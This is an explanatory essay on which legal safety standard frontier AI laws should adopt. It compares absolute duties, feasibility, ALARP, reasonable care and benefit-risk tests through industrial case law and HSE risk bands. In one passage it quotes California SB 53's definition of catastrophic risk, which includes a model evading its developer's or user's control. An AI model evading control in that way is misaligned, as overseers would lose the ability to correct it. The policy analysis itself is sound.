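# Absolute safety or reasonably practicable risk reduction: which legal standard should frontier AI law use?

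## What a legal safety standard decides

A legal safety standard is the part of a law that sets how much danger a person or company may leave in place. Such standards cover factories, railways, nuclear plants, medicines and cars, and their wording differs by field. Some laws require a safe result, while others require only the care a sensible person would take. American states have begun to pass safety laws for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and Congress has bills of its own. Legislators drafting these laws can choose from largely the same wordings.

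Everyday talk about safety tends to hide the choice between legal standards. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described a possible order under which powerful models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Taken literally, that is a very strict standard. The order issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

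Any safety standard has to settle four matters:

- how much risk may remain once the company has done its duty (the residual risk)
- whether the cost of a safeguard is a reason for leaving it out
- who has to prove that the company complied, or that it did not
- what follows a breach.

Where a statute is silent on one of these, a court or regulator ends up supplying the answer.

### The standards in order of strictness

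A machine guard shows how the wordings differ. Suppose a worker feeds a workshop's metal press by hand. With no guard, the expected harm over the life of the press is $50,000, based on the likelihood and severity of injuries. The workshop's owner can buy three safeguards, each added to the ones before it. The figures are invented, and courts seldom have such exact ones.

| Safeguard | Added cost | Expected harm that remains | Added cost per dollar of harm removed |
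|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50,000 | – |
| Fixed barrier | $1,000 | $10,000 | about $0.03 |
| Interlock that stops the press when the barrier opens | $10,000 | $4,000 | about $1.67 |
| Robot feeder | $100,000 | $500 | about $29 |

An absolute duty is a legal duty to achieve a safe result, and no showing of cost, difficulty or care excuses a failure. If the law forbids any danger of contact between a hand and the moving tool, the workshop's owner breaks it even with all three safeguards in place, because $500 of expected harm remains. The owner must remove the remaining danger or stop using the press. Lawyers sometimes also call a rule absolute when it requires a particular device and allows no excuse for lacking it. Under a rule that every press must have an interlock, for example, an owner who fits one has complied even if the press later crushes someone's hand.

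A feasibility standard requires a company to reduce risk as far as technology allows, and in some versions as far as the industry's finances allow, without weighing cost against benefit. Robot feeders are available, so if workshops in the trade can buy them and stay in business, this owner must buy one, even though each dollar of harm removed costs $29. The owner may lawfully leave the last $500 of harm in place as long as no available technology would remove it.

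ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", takes cost into account but gives more weight to safety. British statutes use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". The owner must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth, a point known as gross disproportion. The interlock costs only two-thirds more than the harm it prevents, so the owner must fit it. The feeder's cost is almost certainly grossly disproportionate, so the owner would not have to fit it. ALARP alone does not limit the remaining risk, so a very dangerous press with no affordable guard could lawfully keep running. Regulators can address this by adding a tolerability limit, a level of risk above which an activity may not normally continue, whatever it would cost to reduce the risk.

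Reasonable care, the standard of negligence law, requires the precautions that a reasonable person in the same position would take. The barrier is clearly required, since it prevents $40,000 of harm for $1,000. The owner may leave off the interlock if only cost and harm are weighed, although a court might disagree if every other workshop in town had one. Statutes that forbid "unreasonable risk" usually lead to a similar weighing, but they apply the test to the danger that remains rather than to the owner's conduct, so a careful owner can still fail it. An early version of New York's frontier AI law, published by the New York State Senate in 2025, would have required developers to write tests for whether a model "poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Legislators later replaced that text.

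A benefit-risk test compares the product's total benefit with its total danger. If the press will produce $2 million of benefit over its life, $50,000 of expected harm is small by comparison, and the press passes with no guard. The test can also be harsher than its low place in this order suggests. A press that makes nothing anyone wants fails even with every safeguard fitted, while ALARP with no tolerability limit would allow it to run. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a test of this type, under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

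The least demanding wording is a duty to publish a safety plan and follow it. If the workshop owner promises a fixed barrier and a monthly inspection in the plan, skipping an inspection breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt, but leaving an interlock out of the plan doesn't. California adopted this model in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The penalty clause for failing to follow that framework has no exception for a developer that took reasonable care, so the duty is strict in form. But the developer writes most of what it has to comply with, because the statute lists topics for the framework to cover and sets no acceptable level of risk.

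### Proof, penalties and the moment a duty applies

None of these wordings alone settles who carries the burden of proof. Suppose an inspector finds the press without an interlock and the standard is ALARP. The prosecutor ordinarily has to show that fitting one was reasonably practicable, but under a reverse burden of proof the owner has to show that it was not. The difference matters most when one side holds nearly all the evidence, and the owner knows far more than the inspector about what the press costs to run and how it has failed before.

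The consequences of a breach vary just as much, and may include a fine, a prison sentence, an order to shut the machine down, the loss of a licence or a bill for damages. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The law's heavier duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. New York's legislators first set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Some of the federal bills would let the government stop a release, which could cost a developer much more than these fines.

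The timing of enforcement also matters. Some duties apply before anyone is harmed. An inspector can order the owner of an unguarded press to stop using it immediately, and a prosecutor need not wait for an injury. Liability follows harm. If a worker loses a finger and sues, a court decides whether the owner must pay. Reasonable care is usually applied in lawsuits after an accident, but legislators can also write it into a duty that a regulator enforces in advance.

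People often confuse strict liability with an absolute duty to be safe, because under both a company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Strict liability requires a company to pay for the harm it causes but forbids nothing in advance. A workshop under strict liability may run the bare press for twenty years if it compensates anyone who gets hurt, and it owes nothing if nobody does. Under an absolute duty, running the unsafe press is unlawful from the first day, even if the owner offers to pay for every injury. Strict liability also leaves the owner to decide which safeguards are worth buying, and an owner who counts only the expected compensation would buy the barrier in the table but not the interlock.

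A statute can both set safety duties and impose liability for harm, or it can leave one of these to the general law. SB 53 penalises a developer for departing from its own framework whether or not harm follows. Its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies, so an injured person can still bring any claim that California law already allowed. The SAFE AI Act, a new federal proposal, would combine government safety standards that models must meet in advance with liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call that liability regime ambitious in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

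### Frontier developers, catastrophic risk and safety cases

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. "Most capable" is hard to measure in a statute, so legislators use stand-ins. California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and reserves its fuller duties for "large" developers with revenue above $500 million. New York now uses the same revenue threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also counts spending, defining a large frontier developer as one that over three years took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A young laboratory with rich investors and few customers could meet that definition but not California's.

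Catastrophic risk has a fairly settled meaning in American frontier AI law. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that was already public in much the same form does not count. CSIS found that the European Union's definition is broader and includes infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. Researchers sometimes use a much higher threshold of tens of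 thousands of deaths. These definitions establish which harms a law covers, while the safety standard determines how probable such a harm may be before a developer has to act.

A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a particular use of a system would be acceptably safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Usually the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer checks it, and someone with authority decides whether to go ahead. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument is convincing. Safety cases developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics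 complained that fixed design rules did not push companies to examine their systems as a whole. Critics of safety cases think a weak one can give false assurance, and there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work.

The framework that SB 53 requires is a company-wide policy, while a safety case is about one system and must also justify that policy. Even if a model stayed below every danger threshold in the framework, the developer must explain in the safety case why staying below those thresholds makes the model safe enough. This requires a definition of "safe enough". In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat risk as unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least one in ten million per year. Under an absolute duty or a benefit-risk test, the same evidence would have to support a quite different conclusion.

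### Why the choice is open in late 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's equivalent, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois SB 315 also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

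CSIS surveyed state proposals up to June 2026 and concluded that the most demanding had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had become law. California's governor vetoed one demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Stronger proposals have appeared since mid-2026. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a second RAISE Act in New York would give regulators more authority over model development, require independent audits and possibly limit the computing power that companies use.

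By December 4, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, according to Hashim and colleagues: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. They range from requiring a licence for each advanced model to setting no binding federal safety standards. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could keep or adopt a stricter standard than whatever Congress picks. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want states to have that option, and they call their proposal a floor for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Representative Don Beyer adds there that they are still seeking experts' input on the text, which is now a discussion draft and can still change.

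## How courts have applied absolute safety duties

Legislators have written absolute duties mostly for factories and food, and some judges have enforced them even when that made a useful machine unusable. Other judges found ways to avoid enforcing them. Legislators in Britain, Australia and the United States later loosened several of these duties.

### Britain's duty to fence dangerous machines

Under section 14(1) of Britain's Factories Act 1937, factory owners had to securely fence "every dangerous part of any machinery" unless the part's position or construction already made it as safe as fencing would. The section made no exception for cost. If a fixed guard would get in the way of the work, the owner could instead fit a device that automatically kept the operator from touching the part.

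On 27 November 1951 a fitter named Frost was grinding a small piece of metal at the John Summers steelworks near Chester when it flicked forward and crushed his thumb against the grindstone. A hood covered the top and back of the stone and a rest stood below, leaving six or seven inches exposed for grinding. Frost had 25 years' experience, and his own engineering expert thought the machine perfectly normal. The trial judge ruled for the company because a completely covered grindstone would be unusable.

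Frost won on appeal by two votes to one. Lord Justice Somervell, dissenting in the Court of Appeal's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (1954), wrote that "Parliament cannot have intended to prohibit the use of rotating grindstones". But he conceded that a 1944 ruling bound his court to accept that section 14 could prohibit a machine's use. The company appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. It argued that it had to fence the stone only as far as continued use allowed, according to LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (2018). The Lords rejected the argument and held the duty absolute. The official report of the House of Lords' decision, *John Summers & Sons Ld. v Frost* (1955), includes the phrase "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable" in its heading.

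Courts still had to judge whether a part was "dangerous" under the section. A part met that test only if people could reasonably anticipate injury from using it without protection, and a single accident did not prove that. Employers had to allow for workers' lapses, as the case note *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost* explains. Once a part was found dangerous, an employer could not excuse a missing guard by arguing that it would cost too much or make the machine unusable.

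British factories went on using grindstones anyway. In a 1963 debate (Hansard, *The Factories Act 1961 Section 14(2)*), Viscount Hailsham accepted for the government that only complete enclosure would count as secure fencing for a grindstone, and said that "this cannot be done" because the worker has to reach the wheel. Ministers eventually made a special rule, the Abrasive Wheels Regulations 1970, which required a guard to enclose the whole wheel except the part in use, and required no guard where the work made one impracticable. The regulations came into operation on 2 April 1971 (Oldridge, *know the law*, 1971). In the sixteen years before that, any factory with an ordinary grindstone was presumably breaking the law whenever somebody used it.

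Much the same had happened with circular saws. In a 1919 case, an employer had removed the guards from a saw so that it could cut very large logs. The jury found that secure fencing was not commercially practicable, but the appeal judges still held the employer liable. Hailsham told the Lords that nobody could work a circular saw without a gap of about two inches for the wood, so the government used its power to make regulations to relax the duty to "so far as practicable".

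Judges also limited which dangers the fencing duty covered. In *Nicholls v Austin* (1946), a woodworking machine threw a splinter into a worker's eye. She lost because the Lords thought a fence was meant to keep the worker out, not to keep the machine's products in. They applied the same reasoning to a case in which a drive belt broke, lashed over a five-foot fence and hit a man. That reasoning later led to the decision in *Sparrow v Fairey Aviation* (1962). A lathe worker's scraper caught on the unfenced jaws that gripped the workpiece, and the jolt threw his hand against another part of the machine. He lost because only his tool had touched the jaws.

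The duty was still absolute for the dangers it covered, but it no longer covered flying pieces, which caused about 2,500 of some 32,000 machinery accidents a year. Lord Denning, a well-known judge, said in the 1963 debate that the law had become "illogical, inconsistent and absurd". Lord Shepherd wanted Parliament to restore the wider duty and let ministers exempt machines for which it was impracticable. Hailsham disagreed, saying that a fence will not stop a shattered flywheel, which can go through a wall, and that goggles protect a worker's eyes from metal chips better than a fence does. He preferred a separate regulation for each kind of machine, with less strict duties where an absolute one did not suit the danger. Shepherd withdrew his motion.

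Shepherd and Hailsham disagreed about who should make an absolute duty bearable. Under Shepherd's plan, the duty covers every machine from the start, and users must wait for an exemption. Under Hailsham's, the duty does not apply to a danger until officials have studied it and written a regulation. Hailsham admitted that critics of the long delay over the grinding-wheel rules had a point.

### Hidden defects in work equipment

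Judges hesitated much less in applying the differently worded absolute duty in regulation 6(1) of the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1992, which required every British employer to ensure that work equipment was "maintained in an efficient state, in efficient working order and in good repair".

On 29 July 1994 a postman named Stark was delivering mail in Hull when part of his bicycle's front brake broke and lodged in the wheel. He went over the handlebars and was seriously injured. Either metal fatigue or a manufacturing defect had weakened the part, and the trial judge found that even "a perfectly rigorous examination would not have revealed this defect". The Post Office usually replaced its bicycles after ten years but kept some longer, and the judge did not fault it for keeping this one, which was in its fourteenth year. He dismissed Stark's claims for negligence and for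 breach of the regulation.

Stark appealed only on the regulation, and the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in *Stark v Post Office* (2000). Lord Justice Waller relied on a 1949 House of Lords case about a lift whose brake had failed. The lift's owner had taken every practical step to maintain it, and no one could explain the failure even afterwards. The Lords still held the owner liable because the owner's duty, worded almost identically to the Post Office's, described "a result to be achieved rather than the means of achieving it". Stark's bicycle was not in efficient working order when the brake broke, so the Post Office had breached its duty.

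The Post Office's lawyers pointed out that the regulation covered every piece of work equipment, however harmless, and that a breach was also a crime. The old factory legislation had excused employers from criminal penalties if they had taken all reasonable steps, but the newer law had no such excuse. The lawyers asked the court to read "where possible" or "as far as is reasonably practicable" into the regulation. They added that the European directives behind it did not demand an absolute duty. Waller agreed about the directives but replied that they set only minimum standards. He thought the drafter had deliberately reused words that the courts had treated as absolute for decades.

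According to the Law Gazette's *Regulation 5(1) of the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998*, the government kept the wording when it replaced the regulations in 1998, and foreseeability of injury remained irrelevant. Judges set some limits, however. In 2001 the Court of Appeal refused to find that a bus was badly maintained just because rainwater had made its step wet.

### What counts as a safe workplace

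Judges had more room to interpret the word "safe". Section 29(1) of the Factories Act 1961 required employers to make and keep every workplace safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty as a whole was never absolute, but courts first asked whether the workplace was safe. If it was not, the employer had to show that making it safe was not reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagreed about whether "safe" itself had an absolute meaning.

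Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire from 1971 and lost some of her hearing. Until 1989 the noise there averaged between 85 and 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, within the limit of 90 that a 1972 government code of practice recommended. The Court of Appeal decided that a workplace that damages someone's hearing is unsafe, whatever people believed at the time, and held the employer liable from January 1978.

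The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two, according to its summary of *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). Employers with average knowledge could rely on the code and owed no damages for failing to act before 1990, but two companies that had understood the danger earlier could be liable from 1985. Lord Mance wrote in the leading judgment that there is "no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety" and that courts must judge safety by the knowledge and standards of the time. Otherwise, he argued, they would be applying the view of safety current at the trial to decisions that employers had made decades earlier.

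Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, dissenting, thought that foreseeability was relevant only to what was practicable, not to what was "safe". They also thought that by 1976 employers should have known that noise below 90 decibels could damage hearing and that ear protection was affordable. A critic quoted in the Solicitors Journal's *Safety is not an 'unchanging concept'* said that "safe means safe" and argued that Mrs Baker's workplace was not safe because years of noise had injured her, whatever anyone knew at the time.

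Under Lord Mance's reading, a workplace that injures people can still count as safe if nobody yet understands the danger or if official guidance underestimates it, which is a problem for new technologies. The dissenters' reading partly solves this problem, but it means a workplace can be judged unsafe because of facts that nobody could have known, and the employer must then prove that prevention was impracticable.

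### Britain's 2013 reform

Parliament soon took most cases like Stark's out of the civil courts. The government had commissioned the risk researcher Ragnar Löfstedt to review health and safety law, and his review appeared as *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (2011). In an article about his proposals, *Reclaiming Workplace Health and Safety for All*, Löfstedt argued for limiting strict liability because it burdened employers and seemed inconsistent with the "reasonably practicable" qualification in most of the regulations. The government agreed in its impact assessment that it was unfair for an employer to owe damages "despite having taken all reasonable steps".

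Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the government promised to review the regulations by June 2013 and either weaken the duties or keep them but stop injured workers from suing over them. The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 ended civil claims for breach of health and safety regulations, with a few exceptions, and left the criminal duties in place. A postman in Stark's position would now normally have to prove that somebody was at fault. His employer would still be committing an offence, but a prosecutor would decide whether to bring a case.

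The 2013 Act separated compensation from prevention, as Hailsham had wanted to do in 1963. He said the early Factories Acts had created criminal offences without mentioning damages, and that nobody realised until 1898 that workers could sue for a breach. He thought it dishonest for Parliament to create a duty it could not justify enforcing just so that a few more injured workers could collect money. But the Act kept a duty that an employer can breach without fault, and removed the remedy that had given that duty most of its practical value to workers.

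### The duty to "ensure" safety in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales wrote its general duty in stricter terms than Britain did. Section 15 of its Occupational Health and Safety Act 1983 required every employer, without qualification, to "ensure the health, safety and welfare at work" of all its employees. Elsewhere, the Act let an employer escape conviction by proving that compliance was not reasonably practicable, or that the cause was outside its control and could not practicably have been guarded against. The duty was therefore not absolute in law, although courts seldom accepted the defence.

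Graeme Kirk's company owned a farm and left an experienced manager to run it. In 2001 the manager drove an all-terrain vehicle loaded with steel down a steep slope instead of following the road. The vehicle overturned and killed him. The state's Industrial Court convicted both the company and Kirk.

In *Kirk v Industrial Court* (2010), the High Court of Australia quashed the convictions of Kirk and his company. The prosecutor had accused the company of failing to ensure safety without identifying any measure it should have taken. The court held that an employer cannot prove a measure was impracticable without being told which measure is in question. The prosecutor had also broken a basic rule of evidence by calling Kirk, a defendant, as a witness.

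The High Court did not reinterpret the word "ensure" but made it much harder to treat an accident as proof of a crime. In the British lift case, by contrast, Lord Morton thought Parliament had chosen absolute words to spare an injured worker from having to name a step the employer had missed, which can be impossible when no one knows why a machine failed. Kirk was a criminal defendant, and the judges thought he was entitled to be told which step had allegedly been missed.

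Australian governments had agreed in 2008 to replace their separate workplace laws with a common text, so the *Kirk* ruling did not start the reform. Under the model Work Health and Safety Act of 2011, businesses must ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the prosecutor must prove that they did not. New South Wales switched to the new law at the start of 2012.

### The American ban on additives that cause cancer

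The best-known absolute safety rule in American law is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which prohibits regulators from approving a food additive if tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress adopted a similar clause for colour additives in 1960. Both clauses apply regardless of the size of the risk or the benefits of the additive.

By the 1980s scientists could detect much smaller risks than Congress had in mind. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics and drugs applied to the skin, although both had caused cancer in animals. It estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. If all the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had used them, the red dye would have caused at most about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, and the orange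 dye almost certainly none. The FDA argued that Congress could not have meant to ban such trivial risks.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the risks were trivial but still ruled against the FDA. American courts often assume that a statute does not cover trivial matters. The judges declined to do so here because they found that Congress had knowingly chosen a rigid rule after hearing arguments for giving regulators more discretion. They held that Congress would have to change the rule if it had become unreasonable.

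A second appeals court ruled the same way in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The Environmental Protection Agency had allowed residues of four cancer-causing pesticides in processed foods because it judged the risk negligible, and the court set the decision aside. This time Congress acted, and the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from exposure to them. The National Research Council had warned in 1987, in *Regulating Pesticides in Food*, that the old rule could keep newer and safer pesticides off the market while older ones stayed in use.

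The clause still applies to other additives, but regulators have sometimes been slow to enforce it. In 1990 the FDA banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics and skin medicines because high doses caused cancer in male rats, but the dye remained legal in food for another 35 years. In January 2025, after campaigners had petitioned the agency, it withdrew its approval for food and medicines taken by mouth, giving food manufacturers until January 2027 to comply. The agency said that the dye causes cancer in rats through a hormonal process that does not occur in humans, and that the evidence did not show a danger to people, but the law still required it to withdraw approval.

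### Which words judges enforce literally

Judges in these cases tended to enforce an absolute duty literally when its words described something that a witness or a laboratory could check. The grindstone had no complete cover, the brake had broken, and the dyes had given animals cancer. Judges had more freedom with words that call for an opinion. They read a test of foreseeability into "dangerous", and in *Baker* they judged "safe" by the standards of the day. The US Supreme Court similarly held in the Benzene case of 1980 that a "safe" workplace need not be free of all risk.

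Courts would probably treat a frontier AI law the same way. If Congress required developers to prove their models "safe", the word Kevin Hassett used, a court could well ask only whether the model met the expert standards of the time, which would make the duty much less strict than it sounds. A ban on releasing any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon in a specified test would leave a judge far less room to interpret it. But it would share the Delaney Clause's weakness, because a better test might later detect help so slight that it hardly mattered, and the ban would still apply.

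Much of the remaining softening came from legislators and regulators, who wrote exemptions for saws and grindstones, ended civil claims and moved pesticides to another standard. Officials also took decades to finish banning Red No. 3. Some of these changes responded to absurd results, but all of them took time, and meanwhile companies had to guess how far anyone would enforce the law as written.

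### The case for absolute duties

Absolute duties have lasted so long partly because they are clear. Lord Reid, a judge in the grindstone case, said in the 1963 debate that where the aim is to keep workers out of a machine, one can nearly always see at a glance where the danger is. An inspector can tell an employer to fence it without first inquiring into what is reasonable. Reid did not think this worked for pieces flying out of machines, because people could argue endlessly over which machines were likely to throw them.

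An absolute duty also prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that a precaution costs too much. The employer in the circular saw case had persuaded a jury that fencing was commercially impracticable, but this was no defence. The rule helps regulators because companies have the advantage in arguments about cost, but it also defeats companies whose arguments are right.

The strongest practical argument for the absolute duty was that injured workers had difficulty proving negligence. Lord Douglas of Barloch, a solicitor, said in the same debate that a worker seldom knows what has happened in other factories and has little access to evidence against the employer. Several people might lose an eye to the same kind of machine before one of them could prove that employers ought to have known of the danger. Lord Denning called the absolute duty to fence one of the century's most beneficial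 pieces of legislation.

That argument supports paying victims without proof of fault more than it supports banning the activity. Strict liability would have compensated Stark just as well, without making the Post Office an offender for supplying a bicycle with a defect nobody could have found. Strict liability would do less for victims of a disaster so large that the company could not pay them.

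### Evidence on injury rates

Good evidence on whether absolute duties reduced injuries is hard to find. The most relevant figure comes from the Robens committee, whose 1972 report led Britain to base its workplace law on what is reasonably practicable. According to the History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Reflections on Robens*, the committee found that only one in six accidents reported under the Factories Act involved a breach of a specific regulation. It thought the law's focus on machine guards and ventilation had led to neglect of training, monitoring and the organisation of work. If the figure is right, perfect compliance with those regulations would not have prevented most of the accidents, but this does not show that a "reasonably practicable" duty would have prevented more of them.

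Britain replaced its absolute duty on grindstones with a more flexible one on a known date, but the ministerial answers in Hansard's *Abrasive Wheels* don't allow a direct comparison because they give no figures for the years before the change. According to those answers, employers reported 460 bursting wheels and inspectors brought 10 prosecutions in 1972, the first full year under the new regulations.

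## How the reasonably practicable test weighs risk against cost

British mine owners had to keep the roofs and sides of their workings secure. Unlike factory owners, they had a defence if they could prove that preventing a fall had not been "reasonably practicable". Two cases about falling rock settled the meaning of that phrase, and regulators later based the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") procedure on it.

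### Two rock falls

*Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner who died when part of an underground roadway fell on him. The Board, which ran Britain's nationalised coal mines, argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because only some roadways needed support. In a passage quoted in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for British pipeline operators, Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by proving that the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk, which must be "insignificant" beside it. The court added that cost counts for less as the risk grows.

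In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), the roof of a gypsum mine collapsed and killed a man because of a rare geological fault that the usual inspections could not detect. Props might have saved him, but the House of Lords ruled for the mining company. It found that propping the roof was not reasonably practicable, because the danger was so rare and the props would have been expensive and given only partial protection. Lord Reid warned that courts should not lightly excuse an employer who left out a practicable precaution, since lives may be at stake. The company would have lost under an absolute duty like the one in the postman's case, because the roof was not in fact secure.

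### Why Parliament extended the test in 1974

The Robens committee concluded in 1972 that Britain had too many detailed safety rules, that officials could not keep them up to date, and that the people who create risks should be mainly responsible for controlling them. It wanted a few general duties covering every workplace. Parliament adopted this plan in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to ensure the safety of their workers and other people their work affects "so far as is reasonably practicable".

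A duty that broad needs some limit, because no employer can remove every danger from every activity. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, says in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) that without the qualification, Parliament could make bad law by "imposing duties that cannot be fulfilled". The wording also lets HSE set goals without prescribing particular devices. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* calls this flexibility a great advantage but concedes that inspectors and companies must then exercise judgement, which can be difficult. According to Brightmine's *R2P2*, the committee's diagnosis still underpinned HSE's approach in 2001.

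### The procedure

HSE's approach has five steps:

1. Identify the hazards that could foreseeably cause harm.
2. Apply established good practice, or something at least as protective.
3. List the further measures that would reduce the risk.
4. Compare the cost of each measure with the risk it would remove.
5. Adopt each measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate.

Most employers never need to go past the second step. Good practice can come from regulations, official codes and guidance, standards bodies or trade associations, and HSE assumes that whoever adopted it struck the right balance between cost and risk at the time. If an accepted standard requires a guard on a press, the workshop owner doesn't have to compare the guard's cost with the risk, but the guard must be in place however briefly the press runs.

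The later steps matter for high hazards, complicated plants and new technologies, where good practice may be missing or out of date. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of major chemical sites, reduced these steps to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" HSE expected that most operators would have more they could do short of closing the plant.

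The rules on what counts as a cost are fairly strict. An operator may include installation, maintenance and lost production, but not the extra price of a deluxe version when a standard one works as well. It must subtract any savings the measure brings, such as lower plant replacement costs, as HSE explains in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. HSE excludes a company's ability to pay so that all companies face the same requirement, whereas some feasibility standards consider whether an industry can afford a safeguard.

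The comparison also leaves out most of the benefits of the activity itself. An operator asks whether a safeguard is worth its cost, and ordinarily does not have to ask whether the plant is worth having. It also does not have to consider risks outside its control. In HSE's example, a railway raises fares to pay for safety, and some passengers switch to cars, which are more dangerous. The railway does not have to count the extra road deaths, although the government may.

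### Three bands of risk

Edwards did not say how much risk is too much. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that Parliament and the public could debate them. HSE noted in the resulting document that this use of the word "tolerable" was new. It first published guidelines for nuclear power in 1988 and extended them to all industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. The annual risk of death to an individual determines the band:

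| Band | Workers | Public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Maintain good practice; HSE seldom asks for more |

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if society as a whole, though not necessarily everyone in it, will live with the risk to secure some benefit, provided that somebody is controlling it properly. The legal duty still applies in the lowest risk band, so an employer there must adopt cheap and obvious safeguards.

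HSE arrived at the bands by combining three simpler approaches, each of which it thought inadequate alone. A fixed limit protects everyone equally, but regulators may base it on unrealistic worst cases. Weighing cost against benefit sets no upper limit on risk and leaves out ethical objections. A rule that everyone must use the best technology ignores cost, and could require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicine factories. In HSE's framework, the fixed limit governs the top band, cost and benefit mostly govern the other two, and good practice sets a minimum in all three.

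The figures refer to a hypothetical person in a fixed position, such as a child who is always at the house nearest a nuclear site. An employer therefore cannot make a job count as safe by regularly replacing the exposed workers so that none of them faces the danger for long.

HSE acknowledges that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, and about one in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, so even dangerous industries were far below the limit of one in 1,000. Outright bans are also rare. One covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily and is therefore very hard to contain. In most industries, the comparison of cost and risk, or the good practice that stands in for it, almost entirely determines how far risk must be reduced.

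### Accidents that kill many people

A chemical plant may pose a small risk to each neighbour and still be able to kill hundreds of them at once. HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. It based the figure on the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

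In the guidance for chemical sites, HSE extended this criterion to other death tolls by assuming that the permitted frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. The frequency multiplied by the number of deaths then always equals 0.01:

50 × 1/5,000 = 500 × 1/50,000 = 0.01

An accident killing 500 or more people would therefore be intolerable if its chance exceeded one in 50,000 a year. Some analysts give large accidents extra weight because they think people mind one accident with 100 deaths more than 100 accidents with one death each. HSE moved away from such weights after researchers questioned them.

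The criterion is less binding than it looks. HSE told inspectors of chemical sites not to enforce risk reductions where the only concern was the possible number of deaths, but to encourage cheap voluntary measures. It also warned that the figure might not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The figure is probably even less suited to an AI model, whose victims need not live near any particular site.

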